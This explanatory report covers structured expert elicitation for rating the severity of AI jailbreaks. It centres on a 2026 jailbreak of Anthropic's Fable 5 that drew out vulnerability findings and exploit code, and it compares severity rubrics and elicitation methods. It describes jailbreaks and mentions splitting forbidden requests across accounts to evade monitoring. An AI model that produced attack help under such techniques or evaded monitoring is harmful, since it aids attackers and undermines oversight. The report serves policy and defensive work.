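# Structured expert elicitation for rating the severity of AI safeguard failures

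## Why the severity of an AI safeguard failure is hard to rate

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, recorded procedure for collecting and combining experts' quantitative judgments. Engineers, volcanologists and regulators use it when they need a number but lack the data to compute one. Two of its best-known forms are Delphi, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing an anonymous summary of the group's, and Roger Cooke's classical model, which gives more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers.

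AI safety is one possible use of structured expert elicitation. Developers fit their strongest models with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from causing or assisting harm, such as training it to refuse, screening its inputs and outputs with a classifier, monitoring its users and restricting who gets access. A documented report that a safeguard has failed, or was weaker than claimed, is a finding. Someone then has to judge the finding's severity, meaning how much the failure adds to expected harm, either as a number or as a band such as low, medium or high. In June 2026 a company and a government disagreed about the severity of one finding, and as a result a widely used model was offline for more than two weeks.

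### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

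Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. At 1 p.m. on June 12, by Anthropic's account in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026), the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

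Talks followed. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic based its case on uplift, which is what a model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond the tools the attacker already has. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and discoverable with other public models. In a fuller comparison later, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. On that evidence,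 the uplift was close to zero. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Officials spoke of a "national security threat". The presidential adviser David Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration did not see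 other companies' models as threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

Both positions could be right. Anthropic measured what the jailbreak had produced, while the officials seem to have been worried about what it might produce next from a model that Anthropic itself describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Connecting the two views would require an estimate of how likely this technique, or some extension of it, was to unlock the model's dangerous capabilities as well as its routine ones. Anthropic says the technique itself exposed no dangerous capabilities, but neither side publicly estimated the chance that an extension would.

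Anthropic has published more evidence than the government. It named models and described a test that others could repeat, though it had an obvious commercial interest in the answer. The government released neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the action rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and had gone through no interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reports. Even simpler facts are in dispute. Officials say Anthropic initially dismissed the problem, while a source close to the company, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), denies that the company refused to resolve it.

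The settlement did not rate the severity of the June jailbreak either. *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, in Outlook Business, reports Lutnick's stated terms, which were that Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on "protocols and standards", and report malicious activity. These are all promises about future conduct.

No agreed procedure existed that could have settled the dispute. Anthropic wrote afterwards that the industry had no consensus on how to describe a jailbreak's severity objectively, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. On June 26, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still called the severity contested and urged the government to set up a standing process. Smaller disputes like this are routine. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models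 for many of the large developers, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that, in FAR.AI's experience, the labs listen to reports but contest their severity. Rating schemes have since begun to appear, including Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale and a November proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covered in Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

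### What a validated model provides

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a procedure for deciding how severe a failure is since 2000. When an inspector finds that a power reactor's emergency diesel generator would not have started, for example, the NRC assesses how much that mattered with a risk model, a set of linked quantities used to estimate the probability and size of the harm from a failure.

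The model for a plant starts from events that could begin an accident, such as the loss of power from the grid, each with a yearly frequency. It then traces what has to work for the plant to cope, and assigns each pump, valve and generator a chance of failing. Adding up every combination that ends in a damaged reactor core gives the core-damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per year. To rate the finding, analysts set the broken generator's chance of failure to one, run the model again, and multiply the rise in core-damage frequency by the fraction of the year that the generator was out of order. The result determines the colour that the finding receives.

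| Rise in yearly core-damage frequency | Colour |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Green |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | White |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Red |

In an invented but plausible example, a plant has a core-damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year, which would be 8 in 100,000 without the generator. The fault lasted 30 days, so it raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 100,000 times 30/365, or about 5 in a million, which makes the finding white. If the fault had gone unnoticed for a little over two months, the finding would have been yellow. The plant normally handles a green finding through its own repair programme, while anything above green brings extra NRC inspection.

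When plant operators contest these ratings, they dispute a specific input, such as whether staff could have started the generator by hand in time, and both sides can see how much changing that input would change the rating. No comparable method was available on June 12.

A model is validated when someone has checked it against outcomes and found it accurate enough for its use. The parts of a reactor risk model are better validated than the whole. Grid failures and generators failing to start are common enough for records to give reliable rates, but core damage is so rare that there have been few outcomes to check the final estimate against. The NRC can defend its colour ratings because it builds that estimate from common failures that people have counted.

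### What an AI equivalent would need

A comparable model for a jailbreak would need at least six quantities. In the simplest form:

added expected harm = N × k × b × (p₁ − p₀) × L × T

| Quantity | Meaning | State of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| N | Attackers who would obtain the technique and use it | Unmeasured |
| k | Attacks each of them would attempt in a year | Unmeasured |
| b | Chance that, in one attempt, the jailbreak works and monitoring does not stop the attacker | Testers measure the first half; attackers whom monitoring misses leave little trace |
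| p₁ − p₀ | Uplift: the attack's chance of success with the jailbroken model, minus its chance with existing tools | Testers compare what models can do; the effect on real attacks is unmeasured |
| L | Average loss from a successful attack | Some records for common crimes such as ransomware, very few for attacks on a power grid |
| T | Fraction of a year for which the failure stays open | Known once the developer has fixed it |

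This is a sketch. A serious version would treat criminals and intelligence services separately, since they differ on every line. It would also replace the average loss with a distribution, since a few disasters could account for most of the loss.

The best-measured part of the formula is whether safeguards break under attack. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security company Gray Swan, lists the chance of a break within one attempt for 54 models. For requests for help with chemical weapons, the chance is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This fourfold gap would mean four times the expected harm only if everything else in the formula were equal, and there is no particular reason to think it is.

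Testers can also measure how much a jailbreak costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports attacks on four models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A low price presumably raises N, though by how much is a guess. It also changes p₀, because an attacker who can jailbreak a rival model for $300 already has that model's help. A jailbreak of Fable 5 then adds only the help it gives beyond the rival's. Anthropic made this argument in June, and it makes severity depend on which models other companies have released and how well they guard them. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already listed the choice of baseline as an open question.

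Multiplying rough estimates gives an even rougher product. Suppose T is known and experts can estimate each of the other five quantities to within a factor of three either way. If their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12 either way (3 raised to the square root of 5), so the top of its range is about 136 times the bottom. The two middle colours in the nuclear scheme, white and yellow, each span a factor of ten, so this range is wider than both together. If all five estimates are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 243.

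Severity ratings are even further from being validated. Validation would require a record of many safeguard failures and the harm that followed each one, but attackers seldom disclose which model helped them, let alone which jailbreak they used.

### Three jobs for a panel

Experts could fill the gap at different points, and the choice matters because the evidence for trusting them is different at each.

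A panel could supply inputs to a risk model. Cybercrime investigators might estimate how many groups would take up a leaked technique within a month, people who attack models for a living might estimate how often it would get past monitoring, and the formula would combine the estimates. Each question goes to somebody who knows the subject, and the organisers can eventually check some of the estimates against what happened. But the panel has to accept the model's structure, so if the formula leaves out a route to harm, good estimates of N and b will not correct the omission.

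The panel could instead directly estimate how much the failure raises the expected damage from cyberattacks over the next year. Experts could then consider routes to harm that a formula leaves out. But they would have to reason through the whole chain in their heads, where others cannot inspect it, and they have almost never learned whether such estimates were right.

Choosing a severity band directly is the quickest of these tasks and perhaps the only one that fits inside a 90-minute deadline. It is roughly what everyone was doing in June, when one side said "minor" and the other said "serious". Unless the bands have numerical edges, as the NRC's colours do, two experts can both choose "high" when their estimates are a hundredfold apart, or choose different bands when their estimates are the same. Bands also tend to be tied to decisions. An expert who knows that a "critical" rating will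 take a product away from millions of people may be rating the remedy as much as the failure.

Testing experts on questions with known answers is most useful when they supply inputs, because the test questions can closely resemble the real ones. It is less useful when they estimate the whole added risk, because experts who judge ordinary quantities well may not judge rare catastrophes well. When experts assign severity bands, the easiest check is whether separate raters choose the same band for the same finding, but raters who share a mistaken assumption would pass it.

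## Scoring rubrics for jailbreaks and how much they leave to judgment

A rubric splits the choice of a severity band into smaller questions and fixes how the answers combine. Software security has used one for about two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A person answers questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which applies the same idea to jailbreaks. Anthropic is writing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

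The CJS scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

### From four scores to one level

Graders score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The table gives the two ends of each axis and the judgment that axis requires. The description of ease of weaponization comes from Anthropic's earlier wording, as quoted in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026).

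| Axis | Low end | High end | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what attackers already have | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | Which existing tools to compare with, and how good the output is |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack | What counts as a separate task |
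| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | How skilled the attackers are at using language models |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to get | How soon someone else would find it |

Anthropic calls uplift "capability gain", and a jailbreak that scores zero on this axis is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. The grader compares the jailbroken model with scanners, exploit kits and similar public resources that attackers can already use. Anthropic's earlier wording also counted "other, weaker AI models" among these tools. Someone still has to decide whether to compare with a rival model as its developer sells it or with a jailbroken version of that rival, and that choice alone could turn a high score into a zero. The grader must also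 assess the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model reports fifty vulnerabilities and only three are real, an attacker needs expertise to pick out the three, so the score should be lower.

Testers can measure part of breadth by trying the technique on a list of hacking tasks, although someone has to choose the tasks. For ease of weaponization, they can count how many retries the technique needs. Ease of weaponization concerns skill at handling language models, while capability gain concerns skill at hacking, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. The grader assumes that the attacker already has the instructions for the jailbreak.

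The discoverability axis covers how attackers might obtain a jailbreak technique. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, the middle of the axis is for techniques that a standard effort by a red team, a group of hired attackers, would find. Past searches give raters some guidance. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours in April 2026 to find a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request. Raters still have to guess how long a criminal group would need. Under the draft, the score can also fall to zero if a trusted reporter keeps the technique private, though this is little evidence of whether somebody else is about to discover it.

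The total score gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, when the developer has no quick fix, or when the jailbreak combines with other open findings into something worse. Reviewers must also judge whether any of these conditions apply, and they may raise the level for other reasons.

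The rule against lowering a level should stop a developer from getting the rating lowered after the axis scores are totaled, but it doesn't prevent low scores on the axes. The most powerful of those scoring judgments, a zero on capability gain, comes before the total is calculated.

Mitchell describes two of Anthropic's examples whose ratings few graders would dispute, one at each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless database-attack example of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0. The Log4Shell example shows more about how much the scale leaves to judgment.

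### One jailbreak at two dates

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging component, that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, and then a present-day model that does the same.

The model behaves the same way in the 2021 and present-day cases. In the 2021 case, capability gain is high because the attacker gets a way into servers worldwide that nobody else has. In the present-day case, every scanner detects the flaw, so capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

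This is how a measure of added harm should behave, but it means that ratings go out of date. In December 2021, the comparison changed within days as scanners caught up, and a grader working from the previous week's list of tools would have overrated the finding. A grader can also underrate a finding if a rival developer has since repaired its safeguards and attackers can no longer get the same help elsewhere.

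The example also shows why reviewers need the power to raise a level. Suppose the 2021 jailbreak had worked only for Log4Shell. Its breadth score would be zero, which would lower the total for what could have been one of the most damaging hacking tips of the decade. Log4Shell exactly fits Anthropic's own description of an output that could justify raising the level, a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software. But a reviewer would have to notice the problem and choose to raise the level, so the final rating would depend on discretion in the kind of case where getting it right matters most.

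For the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same work points to a score of zero on capability gain. The rubric has no axis for the officials' apparent worry that an extension of the technique might unlock much more, so graders could account for it only through discretion.

### What other rubrics count

CNAS proposed four different axes in June, a few days before Anthropic outlined its own. They cover all jailbreaks, including those that get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

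| CNAS axis | Range | Closest part of the CJS scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt, many prompts in one field, or many fields | Breadth, within hacking only |
| Depth | One exchange, a longer conversation, or long tasks that the model carries out as an agent | None |
| Unlocks | Mild or already available help, up to severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team, up to anyone who can copy a published prompt | Discoverability and some of ease of weaponization |

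Depth adds information to a rubric, because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer is less useful to an attacker than one that keeps a model working for hours on breaking into a network. Depth can also change fast enough to make a rating out of date within days. According to CNAS's account of Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the UK institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days.

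The CNAS proposal gives no scores and no rule for combining the axes, so it leaves even more to judgment than Anthropic's. But it would have government testers reproduce each attack, try variants of it and run it against other companies' models before anyone assesses severity. Trying variants would produce the evidence of how broadly a technique could work that was missing in June.

The Frontier Model Forum's framework followed in November. Ferreira describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. Those criteria closely match three of the four CJS axes, so the industry seems to be settling on shared criteria, though that is easier than agreeing on how to score a jailbreak against them.

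A rubric can also rely more on counting. 0DIN, a bounty programme for jailbreaks, sets out a score from 0 to 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The score combines the number of models and vendors that a technique affects, the range of subjects on which it works and how dangerous the outputs are. For a set of standard dangerous requests, 0DIN checks how much of the relevant content an answer contains and accepts a submission at 70% or above. Two people running the same check should get similar results. But the score doesn't measure uplift, so an answer full of textbook material could score well even if it gave an attacker nothing new.

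These rubrics mostly describe the jailbreak technique, but much of the harm depends on where the model is running. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, contrasts a customer-service chatbot, where a jailbreak is a nuisance, with a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems, where the same jailbreak could be a disaster. CVSS left the organisations that used its scores to account for such context themselves, and the newsletter expects most of them to skip that work for jailbreaks too.

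### The trouble with adding the scores

CJS axis scores are ordinal, so they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are. A 3 on capability gain is worse than a 2, but how much worse is undefined. The usual objection to adding ordinal scores is that the total depends on the size of these gaps.

Anthropic could reasonably defend adding the points. Added expected harm is roughly a product of separate quantities, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If every point on every axis multiplied the harm by the same amount, say three, adding the points would be correct. Anthropic does call its scale "logarithmic in spirit". The special treatment of capability gain also makes sense on this reading, since a jailbreak with no uplift adds no harm however many people use it.

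Adding the scores together makes sense only if a point is worth the same on every axis. Suppose jailbreak A, an invented example, gives expert-level help with a single vulnerability and scores 4 on capability gain, 0 on breadth, 1 on ease of weaponization and 1 on discoverability. Jailbreak B, also invented, gives modest help with many tasks and scores 1, 2, 2 and 1. Both total 6, so both get the same provisional level. This treats A's three-point lead on capability gain as equal to B's lead of two points on breadth and one on ease of weaponization.

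| One point of capability gain multiplies harm by | One point on any other axis multiplies harm by | Harm from A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | The same |
| 10 | 2 | 125 times as much |
| 2 | 3 | About 0.3 times as much |

Every row is consistent with the order of the scores, so two graders could follow the rubric exactly, agree on all eight scores and still not know which jailbreak is worse.

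Even within one axis, the steps are unlikely to be equal. Moving from a technique that one confidential reporter knows to one that a red team could rediscover might add a handful of potential users, while moving from there to a prompt on a public forum might add many thousands.

A rubric could still produce a useful score if experts estimated what each step is worth and the designers weighted the axes accordingly. This would be more manageable for a panel than rating each new jailbreak from scratch, because it would be needed only occasionally. But the weights would then be expert estimates too, and would need the same scrutiny.

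### How far trained graders agree

CVSS is the best available test of whether people can apply a rubric like this consistently, because thousands of professionals use it and its questions are more factual than those about jailbreaks. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) reports a study of 196 professional users. The researchers reviewed earlier work and talked with three experienced evaluators to find the parts of CVSS most likely to cause trouble, then had the participants rate common types of vulnerability.

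Participants gave inconsistent answers to three of the system's questions: what position the attacker needs (for example, whether an attack can come over a network or needs local access), whether a victim has to do something for the attack to work, and whether the damage can spread beyond the component that contains the flaw. They disagreed on some of the most widespread software flaws, including out-of-bounds writes, in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a hostile script in a visitor's browser.

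A single such disagreement can change the severity band. Suppose an attacker can exploit a cross-site scripting flaw over the internet without special conditions or an account, and the damage reaches beyond the flawed component, with limited data theft and limited tampering. Under CVSS version 3.1, the flaw scores 6.1 (medium) if the grader decides that the victim must take some action, and 7.2 (high) if not. Two careful graders could easily disagree about this when the hostile script sits on a page that the victim was going to open anyway.

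Nine months later, 59 of the participants volunteered to rate vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them (about 40 people) changed at least one severity rating. The share of individual ratings that changed could be much lower, and the volunteers may differ from the rest of the sample. Still, differences between raters in employer, training or incentives can't explain why a person disagreed with their own earlier rating.

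Graders will probably find jailbreaks harder to score than software flaws. They can look up or test whether a flaw is reachable over a network, but judging how far a model takes an attacker beyond existing tools depends on a comparison that changes monthly. A fair trial of the CJS scale would take little effort. Graders at several companies and agencies would score the same twenty jailbreak reports without seeing one another's scores, then repeat the exercise some months later. Anthropic's draft includes worked examples but no such trial.

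Consistent ratings could still be wrong, and CVSS's record is discouraging here too. Resilient Cyber cites research published by the Association for Computing Machinery that found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines with a decision procedure called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization.

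A newer tool, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 features of the flaw and its surroundings. By the newsletter's account, organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work of a CVSS-based strategy. Its designers could build and check it because security companies record attacks on known software flaws, but nobody has a comparable record for jailbreaks.

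### The case for a shared vocabulary

People who defend severity scores usually argue that they are useful, and seldom that they are precise. Anthropic argues that a common standard would help developers sort new findings and describe risk consistently to governments and partners. The CVSS study gives this some support, since 80% of its participants found the system useful even though 85% considered it inconsistent. Resilient Cyber criticises CVSS but recalls that before it existed, every organisation had its own scheme and people wasted effort translating between them.

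The defence of rubrics is convincing for triage. A security team with forty reports needs to know which to open first, and it loses little if a jailbreak rated medium should have been rated high. A rubric also shows where raters disagree. If two parties give a jailbreak the same scores on breadth, ease and discoverability but differ on capability gain, they can test more rival models to try to resolve the difference.

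The case for leaving severity ratings to judgment is much less convincing when a rating triggers something drastic, such as withdrawing a model. Ordinary inconsistency in the ratings, which a triage team can tolerate, may then decide the outcome.

### Who does the grading

Developers currently do most of the severity grading themselves. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, complain that developers often use rubrics that outsiders cannot see and that differ from company to company, so one developer's top-severity finding might barely interest another. They also argue that developers have reasons to grade low, since companies like to advertise how well their models withstand attack and a written record of a serious weakness could help someone sue them.

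The evidence that developers actually under-grade jailbreaks is weaker than the evidence that they have an incentive to, and it comes largely from the two researchers' own dealings with developers. In October 2025, for example, Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. That is alarming, but it shows that a company failed to respond, not that it graded a finding too low. Outsiders have little chance of measuring any bias while the rubrics and ratings are secret, which is a good reason to publish them.

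Gleave and Barton-Cooper want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and such cases would appear in published statistics. This system would be quick to set up, and the rate at which companies overruled experts would give the public a first measure of how far company ratings fall below independent ones.

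For the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would take reports year-round, grade them against one standard and alert all affected developers and government bodies at once. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988 and coordinates fixes among the companies concerned. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process.

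CNAS would give the job to two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They could draw on classified knowledge of what attackers are doing, which no company or charity has. But the government would be grading findings that it might use to justify its own restrictions, and in June it was a party to the dispute. Resilient Cyber prefers an industry-wide body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author, a founding member of that project, discloses the connection.

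An outside grader would remove the developer's motive to grade low, but not the inconsistency that the CVSS study found between professionals and in the same person's grades over time. Having several people grade each finding separately would average out some of this inconsistency, unless they all made the same mistake. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose having outside specialists check the dangerous outputs, but do not specify how many to ask or what to do when the specialists disagree.

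## How Delphi, Cooke's classical model and related methods work

Anyone who asks several specialists to grade a finding has to decide whether to let them confer and what to do when their answers differ. Four established procedures deal with both problems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends formal elicitation of this kind for quantities that have no track record, including the chance that a safeguard fails.

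| Method | Contact between experts | Where the final answer comes from | Main error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous, in writing | Median of the last round | Deferring to whoever dominates the room |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | Average of the second estimates | Misread questions and overconfident ranges |
| Sheffield | Workshop with a facilitator | A distribution that the group agrees on | Combining answers by formula without combining the evidence behind them |
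| Classical model | None needed | Average weighted by test scores | Trusting experts who are confident and wrong |

A single question can illustrate all four methods. How many of every 100 attacks that use a certain leaked jailbreak would get past the developer's monitoring? The answer is part of b in the earlier formula for added harm. The panel's answers below are invented.

### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and described an early trial of it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). In Delphi, an organiser sends each expert a questionnaire, and the experts reply separately. The organiser then sends everyone the median answer and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, without saying who gave which answer. The experts answer again, and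 the cycle repeats.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. The organiser invites anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half of the group's answers to defend it or reconsider. The median after the last round becomes the group's answer.

Suppose five experts estimate how many attacks in 100 would get past monitoring, and their answers are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 60. The median is 15. The expert who said 60 explains that attackers can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and send them from different accounts. In the next round the answers are 10, 20, 30, 35 and 55. The median has doubled to 30 because the other four experts raised their estimates after learning about this tactic.

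The expert who said 60 might instead have seen that nobody else was above 20 and quietly come down to 25, and the others would never have heard about split requests. The organiser would see the answers converge in both cases, so Delphi works much better when the experts have to give reasons along with their numbers.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) matches each feature of the procedure to a fault of ordinary meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people, which helps because how much someone talks has little to do with how much they know. Controlled feedback cuts out talk that serves personal or group interests rather than solving the problem. Taking the median of the final answers reduces the pressure to conform, because the group can give an answer without everyone agreeing.

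The median is also always at least as close to the truth as half of the group. If the truth lies above the median, everyone who answered at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and the same holds in reverse. Dalkey admits that this is a weak guarantee. A group also pools its members' misinformation along with their information. If all five experts wrongly believe that the developer monitors every account, four rounds of questionnaires will not correct them.

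Organisers usually fix the number of rounds in advance or stop once the answers barely change. Agreement is a poor signal for stopping, since a group can converge on a wrong answer. If the experts still disagree after the planned rounds, the organiser can combine their answers mathematically (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). Delphi does not test how good the experts are, which was one of its critics' concerns. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a review that RAND itself published, called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

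### IDEA

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) adds a discussion to the middle of a Delphi exercise. It was developed because the Australian government needed better judgments about biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues set out the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

Each expert first investigates the question, consulting any source and any person except the other participants. They then give four numbers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the first two. The extremes come first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For the probability of a single event, organisers leave out the confidence figure, since few people can say how sure they are of a probability.

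Different experts will choose different levels of confidence, so the analyst stretches or shrinks their ranges to a common level:

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the expert's stated confidence and S is the common confidence level. If an expert gives a range of 10 to 40 attacks in 100, a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence, the range at S = 90% becomes 5 to 50.

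This rule is convenient but crude. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 90% range should be nearly twice as wide as a 60% range, but the formula makes it only one and a half times as wide. Hemming and colleagues use the stretched ranges mainly so that experts can compare their answers, and they tell experts to correct any range that doesn't match their view. A panel that skipped this correction could end up with ranges that are too narrow, which is the error the four questions are meant to prevent.

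The experts then see everyone's estimates on a graph, under code names, and discuss them. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to reach a consensus. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst averages the lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately.

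Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one expert put the density at 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that it raised the group's average to 10.16. After discussion, that expert and two others changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. Using the median would have avoided most of the initial error, because a single extreme answer hardly moves it. But the expert who gave the extreme answer might have known something the others didn't, as in the example of the split requests, and only discussion could have shown whether they did.

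IDEA assumes that experts can hear one another's arguments and then judge independently. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants and no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. They allow two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks for the elicitation. Nobody could have run it from scratch during the Fable 5 dispute, but a standing panel with tested questions could move faster.

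### The Sheffield framework

Delphi and IDEA both end with a calculation, whereas the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) ends with a distribution that the experts agree on. Oakley's *Expert elicitation* describes SHELF as a package of protocols and templates that Oakley developed with the statistician Tony O'Hagan.

The organisers first gather the main evidence into a dossier so that all the experts start from the same material, according to the blog Healthcare Economist's summary of O'Hagan's work. The experts then meet in a workshop, where a facilitator runs the discussion and a recorder documents it. Before the discussion, each expert privately describes a full range of possible answers. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) covers three ways to do this. An expert can divide the possible values into three equally likely parts, divide them into four, or spread counters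 across a row of bins, as if placing bets.

The facilitator shows these judgments to the group, and the experts explain their differences. The group then has to settle on one distribution. Because people who disagree seldom all come to hold the same view, the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer could reasonably believe after seeing their estimates and hearing the discussion.

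The group answers by agreeing on a few probabilities. It might decide that the observer would give a 20% chance that fewer than 10 attacks in 100 get past monitoring, and a 40% chance that more than 30 do. The facilitator fits a curve through these points and tells the group what else the curve implies, perhaps a 5% chance that more than 70 get past. If the experts find that absurd, they adjust their probabilities and the facilitator fits another curve.

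Discussion can correct an error that a formula would not. Suppose three of five experts base their estimates on the same red-team report. A median or an average counts these as three separate opinions. In a discussion, their shared source soon becomes obvious, and an impartial observer would give the three estimates less weight than if they were independent. Experts can also combine facts that none of them had put together before the meeting.

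The drawback is that the result depends on how the meeting went. Outsiders can't rerun the discussion the way they could recalculate an average, and another facilitator might have led the same people to a different curve. The framework assumes that the facilitator can draw out quiet experts without steering anyone, and that the experts can set aside their own positions when they imagine the observer. O'Hagan, in *SHELF*, thinks that even an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully can do a competent job, though most would benefit from training. That may be optimistic for a dispute in which the developer's staff and government officials both take part.

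### The classical model and its seed questions

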